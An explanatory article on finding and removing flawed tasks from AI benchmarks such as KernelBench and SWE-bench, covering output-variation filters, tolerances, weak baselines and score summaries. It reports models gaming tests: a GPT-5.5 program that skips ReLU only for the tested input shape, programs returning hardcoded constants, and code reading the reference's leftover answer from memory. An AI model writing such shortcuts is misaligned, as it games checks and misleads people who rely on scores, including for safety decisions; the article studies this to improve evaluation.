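# Removing Flawed Tasks from AI Capability Benchmarks: Evidence, Exclusion Rules and Reporting

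## What a benchmark score is and how one bad task can distort it

An AI capability benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to measure how well AI models do some kind of work, such as answering exam questions or repairing software. The result is usually a single number, which people use to rank models, track progress and, increasingly, help judge whether a new model is safe to release.

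A benchmark score stands in for an ability that nobody can measure directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the ability. One plain way a benchmark can lose validity is by including problems that measure nothing. This defect is not rare. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dropped 45 of the 250 problems in one well-known benchmark before using it, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the problems in another are faulty.

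### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark score is based on a set of tasks called a suite. Each task is one problem with instructions, inputs and a grader, which is the set of tests or rules that decides whether an attempt passes. An answer key is enough to grade a multiple-choice exam, while the grader for a software task is usually a program that runs the model's code and checks the output. Most tasks also have a reference solution, the known answer or program that defines what counts as correct. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from January 2026, recommends writing one for every task, because a reference solution that passes proves the task is solvable and the grader works.

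The simplest score is the pass rate, the share of tasks that a model passes. A model's results vary from one attempt to the next, so a pass rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. A model that passes a task on 75% of attempts has about a 98% chance of passing it at least once in three attempts, but only about a 42% chance of passing it all three times.

Some benchmarks measure speed as well as correctness. In these, the speedup is the running time of the reference program, called the baseline, divided by the running time of the model's program. If the reference program takes 10 milliseconds and the model's program takes 5, the speedup is 2x. A slow baseline therefore raises the speedup, just as a fast program from the model does.

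### KernelBench and SWE-bench

Two families of benchmark recur in what follows, because researchers have documented their flaws best.

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write fast code for GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI systems. A kernel is a small GPU program for an operation such as multiplying two matrices. The suite has 250 tasks in three levels: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete neural networks. In each task the model receives a program written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and must produce a faster GPU program with the same output. The PyTorch program's output defines what is correct, and its running time is the baseline for speed. The benchmark supplies no ideal kernel to compare against.

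The grader runs both programs on five sets of random inputs and compares the results. The Scaling Intelligence Lab, the Stanford group behind the benchmark, explains in its introduction, *KernelBench*, that outputs match if they agree to within 0.01, a generous tolerance meant to allow for lower-precision arithmetic and alternative algorithms. The same page describes a task that multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, whose entries are all zero except along the diagonal. The PyTorch program builds the full square matrix, zeros included, and does the whole multiplication. Scaling each row by one number gives the same result, and several models wrote programs that did this and ran more than 12 times faster. The speedup probably reflects both good engineering and a careless baseline.

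SWE-bench's tasks come from the history of real software projects. Users of an open-source project report bugs or request features in "issues", and developers respond with "pull requests", which are proposed code changes. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects for *SWE-bench*. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests and kept only the cases where at least one test failed before the developer's change and passed after it, which left 2,294 tasks.

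The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. Its attempt passes only if every test passes, including the ones that the developer's fix turned from failing to passing and a median of 51 others that check whether older features still work. The score is the percentage of issues resolved. At launch, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96%. The reference solution is the developer's own patch. Much of the later trouble arises because the developer wrote the tests to check that patch, not to grade different solutions to the same issue.

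*Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) surveys the benchmark's many descendants. The two relevant here are SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 with the help of software engineers, and SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and harder.

### Three ways to summarize speedups

A pass rate is easy to compute from a list of passes and failures. A list of speedups leaves more choice. The arithmetic mean adds the speedups and divides by their number, n. The geometric mean multiplies them together and takes the nth root. KernelBench uses a third summary, fast_p, which is the share of tasks where the model's program is both correct and more than p times as fast as the baseline:

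fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct program and a speedup above p) / (number of tasks)

fast_1 is the share of tasks on which the model beats the baseline by any margin, and fast_0 is the share it gets right.

Suppose a model writes correct programs for ten tasks. Nine of the programs run 1.2 times as fast as the baseline. The tenth task is flawed because its correct output is the same for every input. The model's program for that task skips the calculation, returns the constant and runs 120 times as fast as the baseline.

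| Summary | All ten tasks | Without the flawed task |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13.08x | 1.2x |
| Geometric mean | 1.90x | 1.2x |
| fast_1 | 100% | 100% |
| fast_2 | 10% | 0% |

The arithmetic mean is (9 × 1.2 + 120) / 10 = 13.08. Someone who saw only that figure would think the model makes code thirteen times faster, but the gain was 20% on every task that required any work. The geometric mean, (1.2⁹ × 120)^(1/10) = 1.90, is much closer, but it still overstates the 20% gain as 90%.

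The larger the suite, the less one bad task distorts the score. A task whose speedup is 100 times that of the others multiplies the geometric mean by 100^(1/n), which is 1.58 for ten tasks and only 1.02 for 250. In a suite the size of KernelBench, a single such task would raise the geometric mean from 1.2x to 1.22x and the arithmetic mean from 1.2x to 1.68x. One task can change fast_p by no more than that task's share of the suite, however large its speedup. But the effects of many bad tasks can add up, and 45 in 250 could shift fast_p by up to 18 percentage points.

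The dispute over which mean to use is older than AI benchmarks. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued for the geometric mean whenever results are ratios to a baseline, because its comparisons stay consistent when the baseline changes. Suppose program A is twice as fast as program B on one task and half as fast on another. The arithmetic mean of the speed ratios makes A 1.25 times as fast as B when B is the baseline, but makes B 1.25 times as fast as A when A is the baseline. The geometric mean is 1 with either baseline, which rates the two programs as equally fast.

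Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that this measure is "consistently wrong" because it does not track the time a computer needs to finish the work. In Smith's example, one computer takes 1,001 seconds to run two programs and another takes 40, yet the arithmetic mean of their speeds is ten times higher for the slower computer. Smith preferred total time or, when the results are rates, the equivalent harmonic mean. For the ten tasks above, with equal baselines, total time gives an overall speedup of 1.33x. Even if the flawed task took no time at all, the speedup would not be noticeably higher, because the other nine tasks would still take just as long.

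That seems to be a strong argument for total time, but total time also lets the longest-running tasks dominate the result. This is reasonable for a real workload but less so for a suite meant to sample many skills. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) uses the geometric mean. It also takes the best of many attempts and counts a task as 1x when no attempt beats the reference program, whereas fast_p gives such a task zero for any p of 1 or more. Changing the average cannot make a suite's score reliable if many of its tasks are bad.

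### Four kinds of bad or weak task

The flawed task in the example is degenerate, meaning its correct output barely depends on its input. METR describes one such task, mean(softmax(x)). The softmax function turns a list of n numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n, and a program can return 1/n without using the values in x. METR notes that better test inputs or starting weights could probably repair many of the tasks it dropped.

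A trivially solvable task is one that a solver without the tested ability can pass because something lets it avoid the real work. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark, describes model-written programs that compute nothing and still pass, because the grader reads their output from a region of memory where the reference program has just left the right answer. In such a case the task itself may be sound, and the loophole may be in evaluation code that every task shares. If so, deleting tasks one at a time would be the wrong response, because closing the loophole fixes all of them.

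A broken task has a grader or wording that causes correct work to fail or wrong work to pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests import a function named get_annotation, which the developer happened to create while fixing the issue. The issue never mentions that name, so a model can fix the problem correctly and still fail. OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, describes the opposite fault, where the tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes.

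Errors of this kind can be very large. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader marked 96.12 wrong when the listed answer was 96.124991…. After repairs the score was 95%, though some of the increase came from a less restrictive scaffold, the software through which the model acts. Broken tasks can also hurt some models more than others. In a few METR tasks, the instructions told models to reach a certain score but the grader required a higher one, which penalized models that followed the instructions relative to models that ignored the stated goal.

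Uninformative tasks are sound, but every model passes them or every model fails them. They cannot change which model has the higher pass rate, but they shrink the differences between models. If every model passes 50 tasks out of 100, a gap of 20 points on the other 50 becomes a gap of 10 on the whole suite. There is a reasonable case for keeping tasks that every model passes, since a later failure would show that a model had got worse. Tasks that every model fails should be checked first. Anthropic advises that when a leading model never passes a task in many attempts, the task is usually broken.

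These categories overlap. A degenerate task is normally trivially solvable too, and a grader that passes an empty program is broken by any standard. The categories are still worth separating because they call for different evidence and remedies and bias scores in different directions. Degenerate and trivially solvable tasks make models look more capable than they are, while broken tasks can make them look more or less capable.

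Training leakage is a separate problem, in which a model saw the tasks or their answers during training. It affects only the models that saw the task, so the same task can remain a fair test for others. Leakage can also hide a broken task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI judged almost impossible to solve. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included a recollection of the software release that introduced it. Some papers use "contamination" for leakage and others use it for flawed tasks, so it is best to avoid the word here.

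### Who relies on the scores

Researchers use benchmark scores to decide what to work on, customers use them to choose between models, and developers use them in safety decisions. OpenAI says that its results inform decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, and that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. METR is interested in kernels for a similar reason. AI systems that speed up AI research could make development too fast for society to adapt, and many companies track the ability to speed up AI research in their safety policies.

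Anthropic set a threshold of 0.6 on an internal suite of AI research tasks, low enough that any score below it would rule out a worrying level of research ability. It reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. The score is an average weighted partly by each task's quality, so judging a few tasks differently could have put the model below the threshold. Crossing the threshold called for closer scrutiny but did not establish that the model had the worrying level of ability. Anthropic also lists a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified and a kernel-writing task among the safety evaluations for its next model, Claude Opus 4.6. By then, uninformative tasks had become the bigger problem. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's models had reached the ceiling on most of these evaluations, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

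### Why removal can also mislead

The obvious response to bad tasks is to delete them. But the choice of what to delete can bias a score as well.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, a model passes 70. Ten of its 30 failures come from graders that reject correct work, and 10 of its 70 passes come from graders that accept wrong work. The model passes 60 of the 80 sound tasks, or 75%. A team that inspects only the failures will drop 10 tasks and report 70 out of 90, or 78%, which moves the score from 5 points too low to 3 points too high. A team that inspects only the passes will report 60 out of 90, or 67%. A one-sided audit, which checks only the tasks that models failed or only those they passed, can therefore distort a score even when every task it removes is flawed.

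Deleting tasks because the results look too good carries a similar risk. A rule that dropped every KernelBench task with a speedup above 10x would remove the tasks with constant outputs, but it would also remove the diagonal matrix task, where the models had found a real shortcut. Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark's tasks are a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks, and that how people select the sample affects what the score can mean. Deleting tasks changes that sample. Even careful groups disagree about which tasks to remove. Scaling Intelligence Lab kept some of the tasks that METR had flagged, reasoning that their operations look odd but occur in real use.

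## Evidence from the task itself: outputs that hardly depend on inputs

A team can look for bad tasks by running the reference program many times on different random inputs and comparing the outputs. If the outputs barely change, a model could pass the task by returning a stored answer. The check takes little compute, and because it doesn't use any model's results, nobody can bias it toward a favored model, even by accident. It suits KernelBench well because a program that multiplies matrices can be run on any number of new inputs. A SWE-bench task has one issue and one version of the code, so there are no inputs to vary.

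### The filters of METR and Sakana AI

METR applied three filters of this kind to KernelBench in February 2025. The first dropped tasks whose outputs all lie between -0.01 and 0.01, where rounding errors are likely to hide real differences. The second dropped tasks whose outputs vary too little between random seeds, the numbers that determine the random inputs and starting weights. The third dropped tasks whose output tensors, the arrays of numbers the program returns, are too uniform along one of their axes. METR gave a numerical threshold only for the first filter.

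Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, turned these filters into explicit rules. They work at the company Sakana AI and applied the rules to the first two levels of KernelBench. Four of the rules concern outputs:

| Rule | Flags a task when |
|---|---|
| Output range | all outputs lie between -0.01 and 0.01 |
| Output variation | the standard deviation across weight and input seeds is below 0.01 |
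| Axis uniformity | outputs vary by less than 0.01 along an axis |
| Input impact | outputs vary by less than 0.01 across input seeds |

The paper gives no number for the axis rule; the 0.01 comes from the documentation of Sakana AI's *robust-kbench*, the code released with the paper. A fifth rule concerns speed and uses a language model to judge whether the baseline does unnecessary work.

The variation rule is almost identical to the input rule, except that it changes the weights as well as the inputs. The outputs of three level 2 tasks (36, 91 and 96) changed enough when both changed, but not when only the inputs did. For these tasks, a program could compute the answer once for a given set of weights and reuse it for every input.

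METR also found recurrent networks that kept internal state between runs, so their output depended on earlier runs as well as the current input. It rewrote those tasks to take the state as an input.

### How a nearly constant output gets past the grader

The threshold of 0.01 matches the tolerance of KernelBench's original grader. If the correct output stays well within 0.01 of some central value, a program that always returns that value will pass.

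A task right at the threshold is only marginally flawed. Suppose the correct output is a single normally distributed number with a standard deviation of 0.01. A constant equal to the mean then lands within the tolerance in 68% of trials. Ouyang and colleagues' grader requires a program to pass all five trials, which the constant would do about 15% of the time, often enough to matter when a model gets many attempts. If the output holds thousands of independent numbers, the constant has almost no chance of passing. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the constant would practically never fail in either case.

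Some outputs are nearly constant because of algebra. For example, mean(softmax(x)) always equals 1/n for n values. Lange and colleagues describe a less obvious case in level 2, task 13. The reference program performs a convolution, averages the result over all channels and then applies softmax. The averaging leaves one value at each position, so softmax always returns 1 there, because its outputs must add up to 1. The remaining steps turn that 1 into another fixed number. A model-written program that hardcoded the 1 ran about 124 times as fast as the baseline. The range rule misses this task because the constant is not close to zero, but the other three output rules flag it.

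Averaging also makes outputs nearly constant, though not through an exact identity. The mean of N independent values has a standard deviation of σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of a single value. The mean of a million independent standard normal inputs therefore has a standard deviation of only 0.001, and a program that returns zero will pass.

Loss functions, which measure the error of a model's predictions, usually end in such an average. For example, one task computes the mean squared difference between two lists of a million standard normal values. Each squared difference averages 2 with a standard deviation of about 2.8, so the mean is 2 give or take 0.003, and a program could return 2 without reading either list. The tables of Lange and colleagues fit this account, since their variation, axis and input rules all flag the squared-error task and the range rule does not. METR repaired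 some such tasks by randomizing the spread of the inputs. If the inputs have standard deviation s, the expected loss is 2s², which rises from 2 to 8 as s goes from 1 to 2, so no single constant can match it.

Averaging can also hide a wrong calculation. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), Meta's stricter version of the benchmark, describes a task that averages a loss over a grid of 32,768 by 32,768 predictions, with one target value of +1 or -1 for each column. A program written by the model Kimi K2.6 applied the targets to rows instead, so it compared about half the predictions with the wrong target. The average over about a billion entries was still within 0.001 of the correct answer in every test, and the program ran 8.3 times as fast as the baseline.

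METR's third example is relu(x-2). The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so relu(x-2) is zero whenever x is below 2, as it is for 97.7% of standard normal inputs. This alone does not make the task trivial, because the other 2.3% of outputs average about 0.37, and a grader that compares every entry would reject a program that returned only zeros.

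When x has a narrower spread, as it can after a matrix multiplication with small weights, almost all outputs are zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, only about 3 outputs in 100,000 are above zero. If the output has 1,000 entries, a program that always returns zeros has about an 86% chance of passing all five trials. All four of Lange and colleagues' output rules flag a level 2 task of this form (task 9), which applies a matrix multiplication, a subtraction, a multiplication and a ReLU in sequence.

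### Inputs that leave a function nothing to do

Some tasks pass every output rule but are still trivial on the test data. ReLU is the clearest example. If every input is positive, ReLU returns it unchanged, so the output varies exactly as much as the input and no rule about variation will flag the task.

Zhang and colleagues found that the ReLU task in their copy of KernelBench drew its inputs uniformly between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned the input unchanged if it had the shape used in the test, 4,096 by 393,216, and ran a proper ReLU kernel otherwise. The measured speedup was 374x, the highest in their evaluation.

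To catch such programs, Zhang and colleagues run each one on four versions of the inputs:

| Inputs | Errors that the version targets |
|---|---|
| Original | ordinary mistakes |
| Multiplied by 3 | overflow, and rounding errors that grow with large values |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | underflow, and division by very small variances |
| Multiplied by -1 | shortcuts that work only for positive numbers |

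A program must match the reference on all four. The transformations don't change integers or zeros, which preserves structures such as triangular matrices. They also keep the shapes fixed, because writing a kernel for one particular shape is normal engineering. In one example, a fixed count of 64 channels lets the compiler unroll a loop and keep intermediate values in fast memory. Testing other shapes would penalize this optimization and miss the ReLU shortcut, which turns off when the shape changes.

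In 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one of seven models wrote a program that passed on the original inputs but failed on another version of them. Twenty-six of these tasks were single operations. Negation caught the most failures, and only about 30% of those also showed up under one of the two rescalings. The rescalings mostly exposed honest numerical mistakes. One GPT-5.5 program computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which can lose most of its accuracy when the two are nearly equal. Its error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs but reached 0.236 on the tripled ones.

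For its revised benchmark, v0.1, Scaling Intelligence Lab added an optional function that draws inputs from several distributions, including some that are heavy-tailed and some that are strictly positive. Zhang and colleagues argue that varying the distributions cannot catch a shortcut tied to one input shape, but that seems wrong for ReLU. Any distribution that includes negative numbers would expose the shortcut, as long as the shape stays the same. The lab also describes standard normal inputs as the default, which does not match the positive inputs that Zhang and colleagues show for the ReLU task. Anyone reusing the suite should check what inputs each task generates.

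The four versions also miss some cases. One task asks for the running product of each row of 32,768 numbers between 0 and 1. Each multiplication shrinks the product by a factor of about 2.7 on average. After roughly a hundred steps the product is too small for the computer's number format and becomes zero, as does every later entry in the row. GPT-5.5's program stopped multiplying at that point and ran 4.3 times as fast as the baseline. Zhang and colleagues classify it as a hack, which is debatable because zero times any finite number is zero, so the program is correct for ordinary inputs. It is fast because the test inputs make more than 99% of the output zero.

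Tripling the inputs would make most of these products grow instead of shrink. But the reference program then produces invalid values, so Zhang and colleagues dropped the tripled inputs for this task. Keeping them would not have changed the speedup, because the team times every program on the original inputs and uses altered ones only to check correctness.

### From a statistical flag to a proof

A few dozen runs can suggest that an output is constant, but they cannot prove it. Zhang and colleagues used repeated runs to find candidates and then worked through the algebra. They ran all 250 reference programs with three random seeds on each of the four input versions, and looked for outputs that stayed the same across seeds in every version. Only three tasks did, all in level 2, and in all three the output is always zero:

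- **Task 23** applies a convolution, then group normalization, then an average. Group normalization subtracts the mean of each group of values, so the values in each group add up to zero and so does their average.
- **Task 80** takes the maximum of each row, which leaves one number per row, and then subtracts the mean of the row. The mean of one number is that number, so the difference is zero. The last step is the function GELU, which turns zero into zero.
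- **Task 83** replaces every positive value with zero and then replaces every negative value with zero. Nothing else can survive.

GPT-5.5 found all three identities and returned zeros, which gave speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. Testing more inputs cannot reveal this shortcut, because zero is the right answer for every input. Zhang and colleagues therefore excluded the tasks.

Their claim that the outputs are zero whatever the weights is too strong for task 23. Group normalization normally ends by multiplying each channel by one learned number and adding another. The multiplier starts at one and the added number at zero, so the average starts at zero, but other values would generally make it nonzero and let it vary with the input. Randomizing the weights, as METR did for some tasks, might therefore fix task 23, but it could not fix tasks 80 and 83.

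Lange and colleagues had examined the same task numbers a year earlier. Their output rules flagged two of the three:

| Level 2 task | Output rules that flag it, per Lange and colleagues | Decision of Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | all except range | kept |
| 23 | all except range | excluded |
| 44 | all four | kept |
| 80 | all four | excluded |
| 83 | none | excluded |

Lange and colleagues flagged task 83 only for an inefficient baseline, and that flag came from the language model. The task's output is always zero, which should have triggered all four output rules. Task 23's output of zero should also have triggered the range rule. Either these two tasks changed between versions of the benchmark or the automated checks went wrong, and the published results don't show which.

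The versions seem to differ. Lange and colleagues used the original release, v0. Zhang and colleagues do not name theirs, but it is probably v0.1, because their ReLU task is too large to be the original one. Its input has 1.6 billion values, and reading and writing that many takes almost 4 milliseconds even at the peak memory speed of an H100. Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that, on the same GPU model, the ReLU task took 0.013 milliseconds in the original release and 6.97 milliseconds after the lab enlarged it.

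A change of version would also explain task 13. For v0.1, the lab repaired tasks that applied softmax after a global mean. If Zhang and colleagues used v0.1, three tasks with constant outputs remained after a revision meant to fix operations that cancel each other.

Task 44 raises a disagreement about whether any dependence on the input is enough to keep a task. Zhang and colleagues kept it because its output still depends on the input, even though very little calculation remains once a program removes the redundant averages. Lange and colleagues found that its outputs stayed within 0.01 of zero. If that is still true in the newer version, a program that always returns zeros would pass a grader with a tolerance of 0.01, even if the correct output depends on the input. Proof that a task's output is constant is therefore enough reason to remove it, but a task may still be flawed even if its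 output provably varies.

The same point applies to what Zhang and colleagues call false positives. On the original inputs alone, their search flagged many more tasks, mostly deep networks with untrained weights whose outputs were close to the level of rounding error. They cleared these tasks because the outputs changed under at least one rescaling of the inputs. That is reasonable for their grader, which also tests the rescaled inputs. If a grader runs only the original inputs, a constant output might still pass, in which case the flag would be correct.

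### Where the rules are too strict

Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues (2026), in *KernelFoundry*, an Intel system for generating kernels, used Lange and colleagues' filtered set so that their results would be comparable, but they thought the axis rule was too strict. METR's reason for the rule was that uniform outputs are unrealistically easy to optimize. If all 1,000 rows of an output are identical, a program can compute one and copy it. Wiedemann and colleagues saw no such problems in the kernels their system wrote for the tasks in question.

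They also point out that an axis with only two entries can easily have a low standard deviation. Two independent standard normal values have a standard deviation below 0.01 about 1% of the time, so a large output will contain many such pairs by chance. How much this matters depends on how the rule combines the pairs, which Lange and colleagues do not explain. In their tables, the axis rule flags four tasks that no other output rule flags. One of them is L2 normalization, an ordinary operation that divides a vector by its length. Wiedemann and colleagues count 223 of the 250 tasks that would remain without the axis rule and the rule about inefficient baselines.

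The axis rule seems most useful for choosing which tasks to inspect, since a short axis alone may not be a problem. If the reference program does produce identical rows for every input, the task has a shortcut.

The range rule has a different weakness, because small outputs can still contain plenty of information. The softmax outputs for a row of 16,384 values add up to 1, so they average about 0.00006. With standard normal inputs, only about one row in 5,700 contains any output above 0.01. A program that returned only zeros would therefore usually pass a grader with a tolerance of 0.01. All four of Lange and colleagues' output rules flag the softmax task in level 1.

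Yet softmax is one of the most common operations in modern AI, and its output depends on every input. In this example the standard deviation of the outputs is about 130% of their mean, compared with about 0.14% for the squared-error loss described earlier. An absolute threshold of 0.01 treats the two tasks alike, although only the loss is nearly constant. The same objection applies to the task that divides a tensor by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With a million entries, the typical output is 0.001 in size however much the inputs vary.

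For tasks like these, changing the tolerance is the better remedy. Wiedemann and colleagues measure each output value's error relative to its correct size, and accept a program if the error is below 1% for at least 99% of the values. A program that returns zeros for softmax has a relative error of about 100% and fails. The change seems to matter in practice, since 53 of the 229 kernels that Sakana AI had published from an earlier project failed their stricter tests.

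A relative tolerance does not help with every flagged task. It does not fix the squared-error loss, where 1% of the correct answer is 0.02 and the constant 2 passes even more easily than before. If more than 99% of the correct outputs are zero, as in relu(x-2) with a narrow input, the allowance for a few bad values lets a program that outputs only zeros pass. Wiedemann and colleagues propose a second measure, the angle between the two outputs, which should catch this. In task 23, the correct answer is zero but the computed answer is a tiny rounding error, so dividing one rounding error by another could make a correct program fail.

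Rescaling the inputs does not solve the softmax problem either. With inputs between 0 and 1 and a row of 16,384 values, no output exceeds 0.0002 under any of Zhang and colleagues' four versions. Their tolerance is 0.001 plus a small amount proportional to the correct value, so an output of all zeros would pass in all four. Longer rows make the outputs even smaller, and the average would be 0.0000025 in a row of 393,216 values, the length used in the enlarged ReLU task.

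Tightening the absolute tolerance for every task could reject correct programs, because their outputs also differ slightly. A GPU adds up a long list in parallel, and the order of addition affects the rounding error. Zhang and colleagues estimate the typical error as the precision of the number format times the square root of the number of values, which is about 0.0001 for a million values and up to 0.0006 in total after several such steps. Both METR and Wiedemann and colleagues give KernelBench's tolerance as 0.01, while Zhang and colleagues give the default as 0.0001, so the tolerance has probably changed between versions.

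When Zhang and colleagues tightened their own tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of level 1 tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. Its average speedup rose from 0.90x to 1.25x, although the programs were the same. The average covers only tasks with a correct program, and most of the tasks eliminated by the stricter tolerance involved large sums, where the model's programs tended to be slower than the baseline.

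## Evidence from timing: baselines that are slower than they should be

A slow baseline inflates the speedup, so a task can be misleading even if it passes every check on its outputs. A KernelBench baseline can go wrong in three ways: the reference program may do unnecessary work, it may run with a standard fast mode switched off, or the task may be so short that the measured time is mostly program startup.

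Weak baselines are common outside GPU code too. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) compared their method with a weak baseline, so a claimed win is weak evidence until someone has checked the baseline. The rate for the whole field may be lower, because the count covers only papers that claimed a win, where weak baselines are probably most common.

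### Unnecessary work in the reference program

The plainest example is KernelBench's diagonal matrix task. The reference program does a full matrix multiplication, which takes n³ multiplications for n × n matrices, while scaling the rows takes only n². With n = 4,096, the reference program would do 4,096 times as many multiplications as it needs. The measured gain is far smaller because any program must still read and write the data. Even so, the program that Lange and colleagues generated for this task ran 51 times as fast as the baseline. Two similar tasks multiply triangular matrices, in which almost half the entries are zero.

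The rule against inefficient baselines accounted for most of the tasks their filter removed. By a count of their tables, it flags 74 of the 200 tasks in levels 1 and 2, and 62 of those pass all four output rules. Without it, the team would have dropped 26 tasks instead of 88. The effect was largest in level 2, where 52 of the 100 tasks failed only this rule.

The language model that applied the rule, Claude Sonnet 3.7, made some mistakes. A deeper problem is that "inefficient" has two meanings. Level 2 tests fusion, which means combining several operations into one GPU program so that intermediate results never have to go to memory and back. A reference program that runs the operations one at a time is always inefficient in the sense that it lacks fusion, and removing that inefficiency is the skill the level measures.

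Level 1, task 88, which computes a version of the function GELU, illustrates this disagreement. Lange and colleagues flagged it only for its baseline, while Zhang and colleagues present a program for the same function, under the same task number, as a good example of real optimization. PyTorch runs the function as seven separate GPU programs, each reading its input from memory and writing its result back. GPT-5.5 wrote one program that does all seven steps in a single pass, which made the function 8.5 times as fast and halved its memory use. Dropping this task removes a fair test of GPU programming, whereas the diagonal matrix task mainly tests whether the model notices a fact about algebra.

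Other teams were more lenient than Lange and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues kept three level 2 tasks, including task 44, on which the best models achieved speedups above 10x through algebra alone. For v0.1, Scaling Intelligence Lab rewrote some wasteful tasks instead of dropping them, including ones that normalized the data a second time to no effect. METR listed unoptimized PyTorch code as a remaining limitation of its filtered suite. It considers such code representative of small research groups but not of large-scale applications. Whether a baseline is too slow therefore depends partly on whose work the score is meant to represent.

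### A standard fast mode switched off

A well-written reference program can also be slow because of the settings it runs with. Since the A100, Nvidia's GPUs for AI have supported TF32, a mode that runs ordinary 32-bit matrix multiplications on Tensor Cores, which are units built for matrix multiplication. TF32 keeps fewer digits of each number. Zhang and colleagues say it makes large multiplications up to eight times faster, with a negligible loss of accuracy when running neural networks. One line of code turns it on in PyTorch, but the standard KernelBench baseline leaves it off. A model can therefore get a large speedup over the baseline by adding that line.

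To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues tested seven models in May 2026: GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6, two Gemini models (3 Flash and 3.1 Pro) and three Claude models (Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6). Each model wrote five programs per task, without revising them after seeing results. The researchers timed the programs on H200 GPUs and kept each model's fastest correct program for each task. They scored the results with TF32 off and on in the baseline, and with and without their stricter correctness test, which adds altered versions of the inputs.

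With both changes, the geometric mean speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43x to 0.88x. No model reached 1x at any level. GPT-5.5's programs still beat the reference on 53% of tasks, but the losses on the other tasks outweighed the gains.

At level 2, turning on TF32 in the baseline cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the stricter test then cut it to 0.85x. At level 1, the stricter test cut the speedup from 1.37x to 1.17x, and TF32 then cut it to 0.90x. The baseline change thus accounted for more of the drop than the stricter test at both levels. At level 3, the final speedup was 0.92x, and the results for the other levels imply that it started at about 1.15x.

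The number of tasks that each change affected gives a different picture:

| Level | TF32 only | Stricter test only | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 26 | 0 | 58 | 100 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 5 | 61 | 100 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 43 | 50 |
| All | 53 | 29 | 6 | 162 | 250 |

A task counts under TF32 if the new baseline cuts a model's speedup on it by at least half. Changing the baseline multiplies every model's speedup on a task by the same factor, so these are the tasks where TF32 makes the reference at least twice as fast. 59 tasks, or 24%, meet this criterion. In level 2, 37 such tasks were enough to nearly halve the average speedup. If TF32 made no difference to the other level 2 tasks, it must have made the reference about five times as fast on these 37.

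### Whether the new baseline is too fast

The new baseline may have biased the results in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues gave the models the standard KernelBench prompt and later replaced the old baseline times with TF32 ones. If a model's code called Nvidia's library for matrix multiplication without turning on TF32, its time would then have been compared with that of a reference using the faster mode.

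This seems to have happened on level 2, task 94, which multiplies two matrices and then applies four other operations. GPT-5.5 left the multiplication to Nvidia's library and fused the other four, for a speedup of 0.21x. Zhang and colleagues explain that fusion could save little time, because the multiplication takes about 0.8 milliseconds and the rest only about 0.15. That would explain a speedup close to 1x, but at 0.21x the program took about 4.5 milliseconds, most likely because its multiplication ran without TF32.

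Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline penalizes models that hand work to the library, and they defend the penalty as realistic. That makes sense for someone deciding whether to use a model's program or just turn on TF32. But the penalty makes 0.88x a doubtful measure of how well the models write GPU code, because part of the shortfall may come from one missing setting.

A second experiment avoids most of this problem. Zhang and colleagues asked the models to optimize for BF16 and ran everything in that format. BF16 is a 16-bit number format that uses Tensor Cores by default, so the reference and the model's program both run on the fast hardware. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90x at level 1, 1.63x at level 2 and 1.12x at level 3, which works out to about 1.18x overall. Five of the seven models beat the baseline at level 2.

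Zhang and colleagues attribute the 1.63x speedup to fusion. BF16 multiplications finish sooner, so the memory traffic that fusion avoids makes up a larger share of the total time. On task 94, the same strategy now gave 1.70x. Fusion is probably only part of the explanation, since the team's own rough timings for that task suggest it could give at most about 1.4x.

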